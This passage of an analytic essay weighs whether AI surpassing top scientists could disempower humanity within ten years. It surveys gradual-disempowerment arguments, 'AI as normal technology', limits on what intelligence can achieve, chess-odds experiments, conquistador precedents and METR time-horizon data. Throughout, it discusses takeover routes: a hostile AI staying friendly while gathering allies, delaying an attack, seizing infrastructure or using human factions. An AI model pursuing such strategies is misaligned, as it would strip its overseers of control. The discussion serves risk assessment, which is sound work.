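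A reader of the essay complained that passages like these mislead people into thinking that no robot armies are involved. The reader argued that every army worth having would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have overwhelming force whether or not they used it. Christiano seems to agree. He told Filan (2021) that without great care, AI systems would end up running most of the militaries that matter. He still expected humans to put up little resistance. His default picture is of a very rich man who gives his staff instructions, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to blame.

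*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over all three, as machines replace human labour and thought. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Wiblin in August 2025 that states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. Once AI can do both jobs for less, he argued, a government loses very little by ignoring its people. He thinks people could lose their influence this way even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

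Wiblin objected that humans would own the AI systems, so they would collect the profits and be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He added that kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. But he admitted he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share forever.

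Those examples also took generations, so they fit poorly with a ten-year limit. Duvenaud expects the early years to look very good for the average person, perhaps for a long time. He thinks the real danger will come when humans and machines start to compete for something scarce, such as land or power. He puts the chance of losing almost everything he values at 70% to 80% by 2100. Christiano's timetable is shorter. In 2021 he guessed that it would take one to five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human work obsolete.

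### Is that being able, and could people take it back?

It is hard to judge whether AI systems are able to disempower humanity when they aren't trying to. A useful test is whether people would lose if they tried to take their power back and the systems resisted. If they would, the systems are already able to disempower humanity, even if they have never disobeyed an order and never will. The claim could therefore come true well before people actually lost control.

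Perfectly obedient AI is a harder case. Suppose every system would give up its job if asked, but no company or country dares to ask because its rivals would overtake it. People as a whole might have lost control of events. Competition with one another would keep them from regaining it, though a treaty could change that. This looks like disempowerment, but no AI would be able to impose it, so it would not make the ten-year claim true on a strict reading.

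The natural objection is that people can reverse a decision to delegate. Firms drop technology that does not work well, and voters remove governments that ignore them. Jedlička (2026) argues this in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticising Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes things worse and for treating society as a passive onlooker. He expects organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers that AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. The European Union, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so he doubts that they would all slide in the same direction at the same speed, and the slide could reverse.

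Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but they might not succeed. He concedes that the direct effect of the loom-breaking was often short-lived. He also describes how early choices, such as the width of railway tracks, become hard to undo once everyone has built around them. He predicts that people whose living depends on AI would form a powerful bloc to defend it.

Christiano gave Filan two reasons why delegating work to AI would be hard to undo. First, there may be nobody else to give the work to. If AI is far more efficient than any alternative, a country that went back to human labour would be at an enormous disadvantage. Second, the AI systems could stop us from replacing them. He imagined 10 billion humans alongside 100 billion human-level AI systems. If those systems turned out to be working against us, they might already have taken over the machinery we would need to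 replace them, which would be a much bigger problem than a few employees embezzling money.

The second reason applies only to AI that resists. The first also applies to obedient AI, and it gets stronger with time. In the first year or two after AI matched the best scientists, most people who used to do the work would still know how. After eight years, many would have retired or forgotten how, and there might be few young people trained to replace them. A country could pay to keep its people in practice, as some countries pay farmers to grow food that would be cheaper to import. But it would also need to be able to defend itself against neighbours that had automated everything.

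## The view that institutions and the pace of adoption would keep AI's power limited

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, because people and organisations change slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to other important technologies, such as electricity or the internet. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

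Christiano and Duvenaud fear that people will hand over power to AI a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to decide what AI gets to do, but they find this reassuring. In their view, most of AI's benefits and harms come after somebody puts it to use, so companies, courts, regulators and customers have many chances to shape what happens.

### Invention, application and adoption

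Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion (the spread of the products through society). Each has its own speed limit, and faster invention does not remove the limits on the other two.

In a talk to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan splits the diffusion of AI into early adoption and adaptation. Software engineers are early adopters who learned by trial and error how to use the coding agents that companies built. Adaptation would mean reorganising the software industry, perhaps with firms writing their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

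His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first put electric generators where their steam engines had been, and gained little. The gains came nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, when owners rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. For example, Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals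 it missed two thirds of cases.

But the ten years in the claim begin when AI matches the best scientists, not when the first AI products go on sale. If that happened in 2032, organisations would already have had ten years since ChatGPT's release to get used to weaker systems, and would have ten more before the period in the claim ended. Unlike a dynamo, AI that capable could also help redesign the factory that adopts it, by drawing up the plans and writing the software. It still could not make a board approve the plans, though a new company built around AI would have fewer old habits to give up.

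### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A model might be capable of running a bank better than its managers, but it has little power over the bank until somebody gives it access to the accounts and authority to use them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI system. A system cannot remove these limits just by improving its own design.

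The law sets some of these limits. US regulators supervise medical devices, for instance, and after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they brought in rules that included automatic trading halts. Firms also have reason to hold back when AI agents are unreliable. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A firm can safely give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy had risen sharply while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan expects people to work more and more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

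The two authors also expect AI to make people more capable. They think human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, including AI, so better AI would help both sides of any contest. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did, that would seriously weaken this part of their argument.

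However, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They say that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. The same would largely apply to an AI system that broke into computers by itself.

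Slow adoption would still help a little, because there would be fewer robots and AI-run power stations for a hostile system to take over.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that rival countries can match the best models within months, and they expect very capable models to stay widely available. If so, keeping AI's power limited for ten years would depend on the choices of many people, some of them reckless. Caution at a hospital, for example, would not stop a military elsewhere from using AI to make its drones faster.

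People might also choose badly without being reckless. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. The executive could presumably take them back, but Christiano worried about this situation, in which people are formally in charge of systems they can no longer do without.

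### What the adoption figures show so far

More than a billion people now use AI, only four years after ChatGPT came out, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

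These figures are old, and the last one shows how quickly habits can change. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply without organisations having to restructure their work.

The job market might be changing faster. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that firms are failing to hire these workers rather than laying them off.

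If AI caused most of this, it is changing offices much faster than electricity changed factories. But the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The losses in office-based industries also began long before AI threatened jobs on a large scale, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The size of the gap also depends on the comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, looks at five office-based industries and gives a figure twice as large. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations for the investment firm Apollo in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found that real wage growth had slowed since 2023 in the occupations where workers used AI most, but they detected no effect on employment.

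Other figures fit the slow view better. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs. He noted that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Those jobs should be among the first to suffer if AI were rapidly taking over the work. But the figures could look the same even if AI were transforming research, because few people work as researchers and their discoveries can take years to affect anyone else's job.

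Spending on data centres is evidence against this view. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year building and equipping them, far more than a few years ago. Not all of this is for AI, and it reflects the companies' sales expectations, which could be wrong, rather than what customers do with AI. But it may be the most important evidence on the ten-year claim, because the data centres could run huge numbers of AI scientists even if law firms and hospitals never adopted AI.

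None of the figures shows how people would respond to AI that was better than the best scientists. Firms might adopt it faster because it made fewer mistakes, or more slowly because their managers feared it.

### Can AI companies go first?

An AI company can automate its own research and use the results to build better AI, without waiting for hospitals and banks to change. Scott Alexander helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which this leads quickly to superintelligence. He made self-improvement central to his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor and was surprised that they had barely mentioned it.

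There is some evidence that the process has begun. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two (reported in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

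Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are mostly outside the laboratory. Testing a new medical treatment, for example, can take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients, no matter how intelligent its inventor is. Narayanan also says that "self-improvement" is vague. It could mean that a model suggests small changes to its own design and tests them automatically, as engineers have done with simpler software for years, or that AI replaces the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve it. A company that had achieved the first might still be far from the second.

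In a note on Anthropic's chart of how much of the company's research AI does, Narayanan compares research with programming. At many companies AI now writes almost all the code, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. People have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, and writing code was perhaps a third of the job to begin with. He expects that in research, too, AI will do anything people can specify as a task, and people will do the work in between that is hard to define. He thinks this bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control.

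A direct test of AI's research ability also gave this view some support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The three authors still expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with better models.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI has reached the threshold, but the ten-year claim assumes that it has. AI that could not tell which experiments were worth doing, or that wrote papers experts rejected, would not be better at research than the best scientists. Once AI could do these things, humans might remain a bottleneck in research only because people insisted on keeping them involved.

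The argument that the outside world would slow AI down is harder to dismiss, since an AI that matched the best scientists would still need materials, machines and time for experiments. But medical trials are slow largely because people want to be sure that a treatment is safe and effective, and somebody making a weapon could skip most of that testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than it is today. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves full self-improvement. Narayanan thinks a research process with no people in it could upset the balance of control, and that regulators would do better to target such a process than the amount of compute a company uses. So even on their account, institutions might have to act before AI got that far.

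### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

Mohamed El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, is more dismissive of the whole idea. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), he traces the fear of AI to a three-step argument: AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have goals that are lethal to people. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the first step in 1965, and El Louadi says that sixty years later nobody had observed any of the three.

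He thinks that AI has improved because people keep spending more on it, and that each dollar buys less improvement than before. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Yet the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit, even if AI keeps improving.

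Some of what El Louadi wrote about AI's abilities is now out of date. He called the models of late 2025 "narrow", though they could already write programs and pass law exams. AI has since solved well-known open problems in mathematics. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

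El Louadi also wrote that people controlled every stage of improving AI and had come up with every major advance in its design. METR's estimate suggests that AI now does a good deal of that work, though the estimate does not show that AI had the important ideas. He is still right that nobody has demonstrated an AI that keeps improving itself without people. On Anthropic's chart, the share of research at the highest level of automation was still 0%.

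Even if everything he wrote were still true, it would be only weak evidence against a claim about what would happen *if* AI outdid the best scientists. The claim also doesn't depend on an explosion.

El Louadi worries that talk of extinction distracts people from the power a few companies already have. He reports that four firms control 90% of compute. If that is even roughly right, it is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect society as a whole to make many of the choices that a handful of executives could make instead.

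## The view that greater intelligence gives only a limited advantage

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to limit AI's power through laws, contracts and caution. Other sceptics think that intelligence itself gives less of an advantage than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. They think an AI could be much cleverer than any person and still fail to overpower people, either because cleverness doesn't help much with the problems it would face or because it would start too far behind.

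### Good engineers, ordinary chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may far outperform humans in many fields, including hacking and at least parts of science. But they doubt that it would be much better than people at long-range strategy.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if somebody can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. With a long-term goal, such as making a country richer over a generation, nobody can tell whether the plan was good until it has played out among large numbers of unpredictable people. Taking over the world is a long-term goal. They expect the strategic advantage of greater intelligence to fade as plans reach further ahead, just as complex weather models do much better than simple ones a few days ahead but lose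 much of that advantage in longer forecasts.

Barak and Edelman also think that an AI with plans of its own would face humans who had powerful AI tools for short-term work, so it is a mistake to picture a war between humans and AI. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with AI engineers and a human chief executive. If AI adds little to strategy, the second firm loses little by keeping a human in charge.

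Some of Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Future doctors had scored about 1.2 above, yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But in the same data, the heads of large companies had scored higher than the heads of small ones, so quick thinking seems to help. And we may learn little from differences among people about an AI that is far ahead of all of them.

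The argument is weakest where it divides work into short-term and long-term, because, as one reader pointed out, scientists need long-range plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and it was far from obvious that his plan would work until Grigori Perelman used it to prove the conjecture. AI that was better at research than the best scientists would have to be good at choosing such projects, so it would already have some of the judgement that Barak and Edelman expect it to lack. A takeover might also need less strategy than they assume, since breaking into computers and designing weapons are short-term tasks by their definition.

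Barak and Edelman's forecast about training now looks mistaken. In 2022, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, had achieved little outside games. They expected it to struggle with long tasks because any step might lead to a dead end. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, a model completes 100 steps 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Yet even Kapoor and Narayanan now see mounting evidence that agents can manage some very long tasks.

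This does less to weaken the claim about strategy. Writing a program that takes a month is still a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense if somebody can test the program at the end. Nobody can run a similar test on a plan for taking over the world.

### Pinball and prediction

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used pinball to illustrate a limit on prediction in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom grows to two or three centimetres, about the size of a bumper, which is too large for the prediction to be useful.

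Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would allow somebody to predict only about four more bounces. Greater intelligence would not help either, because the missing information is about the ball. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this kind of limit to a mind with any amount of computing power. AI Impacts suggests that if humans, perhaps with the help of narrow AI, are already close to the ceiling on many skills, they might not be at much of a disadvantage.

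The physics is sound, but it doesn't easily extend from pinball to politics. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that an intelligent player can influence the game. The more control a player has, the less they need to forecast. Good pinball players score mostly by keeping the ball where they can predict its path. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another reader said that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead, but denies that such limits would stop AI from outsmarting humanity.

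These replies seem right, but control takes resources. A general with twice as many troops as the enemy can withstand some bad luck, whereas an AI with a few stolen servers might not survive one unexpected inspection. Chaos is therefore most likely to save people early on, while the AI still has few resources.

### Harder discoveries

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that research has diminishing returns. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. Barak and Edelman argue that if AI gets better mainly because developers use more compute, an AI cannot go on improving for long just by rewriting its own code.

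How much AI progress slows as research gets harder depends on how fast the research workforce grows. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes twice as much research as the last, and the first takes a year. With a workforce of fixed size, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four, so AI's ability doubles only three times in the decade. But if the workforce also doubles each time, because the better AI does twice as much research, every doubling takes a year and AI's ability doubles ten times.

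So diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion, but not necessarily. Even in the slow case, AI ends up three doublings beyond the best scientists. Thorstad's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks, like Soares, that the danger comes from a huge gap in the quality of thought. It matters much less to Karnofsky's argument, which rests on the number of AI systems.

### Everything going right at once

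titotal, the physicist who reviewed the research on nanotechnology, pictures the ability to conquer the world as a small target that most minds miss. About eight billion general intelligences are alive today, and none of them can do it. To succeed, an AI would have to be very good at many different things and avoid serious mistakes in all of them. Bobby Fischer was a great chess player who believed wild conspiracy theories, and titotal expects AI to be similarly uneven. Developers will find and correct the errors that matter for its job, but conquering the planet won't be its job.

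titotal also expects that every plan would include steps that no computer could calculate in advance. The AI would have to experiment, which takes time and might give it away.

This argument depends on multiplying probabilities. If a plan has five steps and each has an even chance of working, the whole plan works about 3% of the time. At 80% for each step it works 33% of the time, and at 95% it works 77% of the time. But multiplying like this is only correct if the steps are independent. One of titotal's readers objected that general-purpose models tend to improve at nearly everything together. Companies will also train AI to plan, write secure software and run large organisations, and these skills overlap a good deal with those needed to take control. An AI that was good enough for the first four steps would probably be good enough for the fifth. It might also have several plans and need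 only one of them to work.

titotal's reply to the point about general ability is that specialists win. The world's best triathlete would lose a relay race to a team made up of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. The strongest AI may therefore be a team of specialised systems under a fairly ordinary manager. This is a reason to doubt that one system could take over by itself, but the ten-year claim also covers systems that could do it together.

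titotal makes a better argument about failed attempts. Another reader argued that surviving one weak AI proves little, because somebody will build a stronger one. titotal answered that if a rogue AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, governments would spend far more on safety and watch for the same tactics, and defences might then improve faster than AI did. However, people would get this warning only if some AI attacked too early. An AI that could judge its own chances might wait, unless it feared that a rival AI would overtake it.

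### Chess without a queen

People can use chess to measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. The best chess programs, called engines, are much stronger than any human, but the contest is fairer if the engine starts with fewer pieces, which players call giving odds.

titotal tried it in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, against an engine called Stockfish. titotal's rating is around 1100, where a master's is around 2200, and should have given roughly a one-in-a-million chance of winning an even game. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. The method was to avoid blunders and swap pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, titotal began with 39 points of pieces against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the score would be 27 to 18, a lead of 50%. But when Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed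 about fifty games to win one.

Readers of the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, objected that Stockfish is bad at this kind of game. It assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it does not set traps that only a weaker player would fall into. A human grandmaster who had given away a queen would try to make the position as confusing as possible.

Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. The scores below come from the project's own reports, *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from a 2025 forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. In the thread, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the bots, discussed them with Uri Blass and others. A win counts as one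 point and a draw as half.

| Engine plays without | Opponents | Time for each player | Engine's points – humans' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 – 3 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5 – 0.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Slow "classical" games | 3.5 – 4.5 |
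| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 – 14.5 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 – 9 |
| Queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 – 20 |
| Queen | Players rated over 3000 online at this speed | 1 minute | 363 – 83 |

An older engine, Komodo, had won only three games and lost ten in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, one of those grandmasters, David Smerdon, described blundering in the first game and then winning the match comfortably. But The Spectator Australia reported that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost a series of fast games against the specially trained Leela by 14 to 2. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum member who watched him play noticed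 that the bot chose the trickiest move over the strongest and avoided swapping pieces. This style directly counters the method titotal used.

The amount of material that skill can replace rose a great deal once people trained an engine for the handicap. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), Kaufman cited a survey of three-minute games in which the engine played White without its queen. A human needed an online rating of 2767 to break even. Anyone who had used titotal's games to decide how big a lead was safe would have badly underestimated the lead they needed.

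Time to think matters almost as much as pieces. Kaufman estimates that when the engine starts without a rook, people play about 600 rating points better in slow games than in three-minute ones. He expects that, given hours to think, a player rated about 2400 would match the engine at those odds, and one rated about 2600 would match it when it starts without a knight. Even then, people have little room for error. In the Jerusalem tournament, nobody beat the engine with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

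titotal is still right that some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill. But nobody knows how large a handicap AI would have in a real conflict, or how large a handicap it could overcome.

Chess is also a poor model of such a conflict. Both players see the whole board, follow fixed rules and take turns. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. A hostile AI would not have to wait for its opponent to respond before acting again, as a chess engine must even if it thinks a thousand times faster. A weak AI could also stay friendly while it gathered money and allies, whereas an engine can't delay the game until it has more pieces. One reader argued that extra intelligence stops helping at a very low level in noughts and crosses, but keeps helping up to a much higher level in chess. The reader expected it to help far more in the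 real world, where there are vastly more possible moves.

Other differences favour people. They could cut off an AI's electricity or, in titotal's example, send a missile towards its servers, which chess players cannot do to an engine. Leela's odds bots had also played more than a million games by December 2025, and they could start again after every loss. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers, but not the whole thing against the real world, and it might get only one attempt.

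### Other animals and small armies

Barak and Edelman think that humans' dominance over other animals is a misleading guide to how AI would fare against humans. People who expect AI to win often cite this dominance because it comes from intelligence rather than strength. In Barak and Edelman's view, humans crossed a threshold when we became able to build on one another's knowledge, and individual intelligence has not held us back since. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was cleverer. Our hunter-gatherer ancestors had the same brains as we do but far less power.

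This does suggest that intelligence can take a very long time to turn into power, which makes a ten-year limit harder to defend. But if shared knowledge is what made humans powerful, AI would start with an advantage our ancestors lacked, because every copy would have most of what humans now know. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens a year. At that rate, a worker would need half a million years to get through the trillion tokens that Barak and Edelman expected developers to use in training.

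Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, because a large advantage in intelligence can be of little help in persuading, as when a human tries to talk a dog out of a bone. But humans still control where the dog lives and when it eats.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write AI 2027, argued in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that someone could take over the world without first being stronger than everyone else combined. His precedents were human conquerors. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, and brought down the empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro did much the same to the Incas. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but by 1513 he had captured key ports around the Indian Ocean.

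Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' weapons were better but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the conquerors also relied on skill at strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. If so, AI might not need miraculous technology to disempower humanity.

Kokotajlo's readers objected that historians such as Alfred Crosby attribute much of the conquistadors' success to smallpox and other European diseases, which killed huge numbers of people in the Americas. He replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would have been far stronger than Cortés's small force. But an empire that loses most of its people may also lose its commanders and its ability to organise, so its power could fall by much more than 90%. In a later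 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

Local allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army, so the war was largely between peoples who already lived in Mexico. This partly supports Kokotajlo's case, because it shows that a small group can win by taking sides in other people's quarrels. An AI could try the same thing, with one human faction supplying the soldiers, but it would need those people to keep cooperating until it no longer depended on them.

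Kokotajlo concludes only that a small force can occasionally conquer a much larger one. He doubts that luck alone explains three such victories by men from the same part of Europe within a few decades. Even so, occasional success is not enough to support the ten-year claim.

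## How near the threshold is and how fast AI would improve after it

The ten-year period had probably not begun by December 2026. AI had overtaken people in parts of mathematics and was doing a growing share of AI research, but it was still far behind them in sciences that depend on laboratory work.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the spacing of prime numbers. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the model's six papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets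 a computer check every step.

The best mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades without solving them, so AI has probably passed the threshold for answering questions that somebody has already asked. It is less clear whether AI is as good at choosing questions, since people picked both of these long ago.

The most prominent claim in biology is much weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported a month later that nobody yet knew what the system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same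 finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

Even by Anthropic's account, the agents were searching data that people had already collected. That work is useful, but it is little evidence of whether AI could decide which experiment to run, carry it out and notice that a sample was contaminated. Bensinger wants his threshold to include running experiments, and AI has not reached that threshold in any laboratory science.

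His wording leaves open whether AI must beat the best people in every field or only on balance. If it must beat them in every field, the date depends on the slowest one, which is likely to be a laboratory science. But a looser reading may be a better guide to danger, because AI that led only in mathematics, software and AI research could use those skills to improve itself and catch up in the other fields later.

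### How long a task AI can finish

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and at that pace they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

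The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 hours or 62. The doubling time could also be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

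Some tenfold increases in AI's time horizon are harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models could get from three minutes to thirty fairly easily. Going from thirty minutes to five hours was much harder. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked, but this does not account for the growth since March 2025, which started from about an hour.

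A more serious problem is that most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR has started to test judgement as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI also found a recent acceleration in AI's abilities mainly in programming and mathematics.

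AI agents also look less capable in records of AI companies' own work than in METR's tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That would put the horizon for OpenAI's research at roughly two to four hours, not 27. The agents were good at checking on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

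In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) made a similar comparison for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. Critics replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Either could shrink the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for a factor of 33. METR's horizons are probably a poor guide to how much real research people could hand over to AI today.

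### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised.

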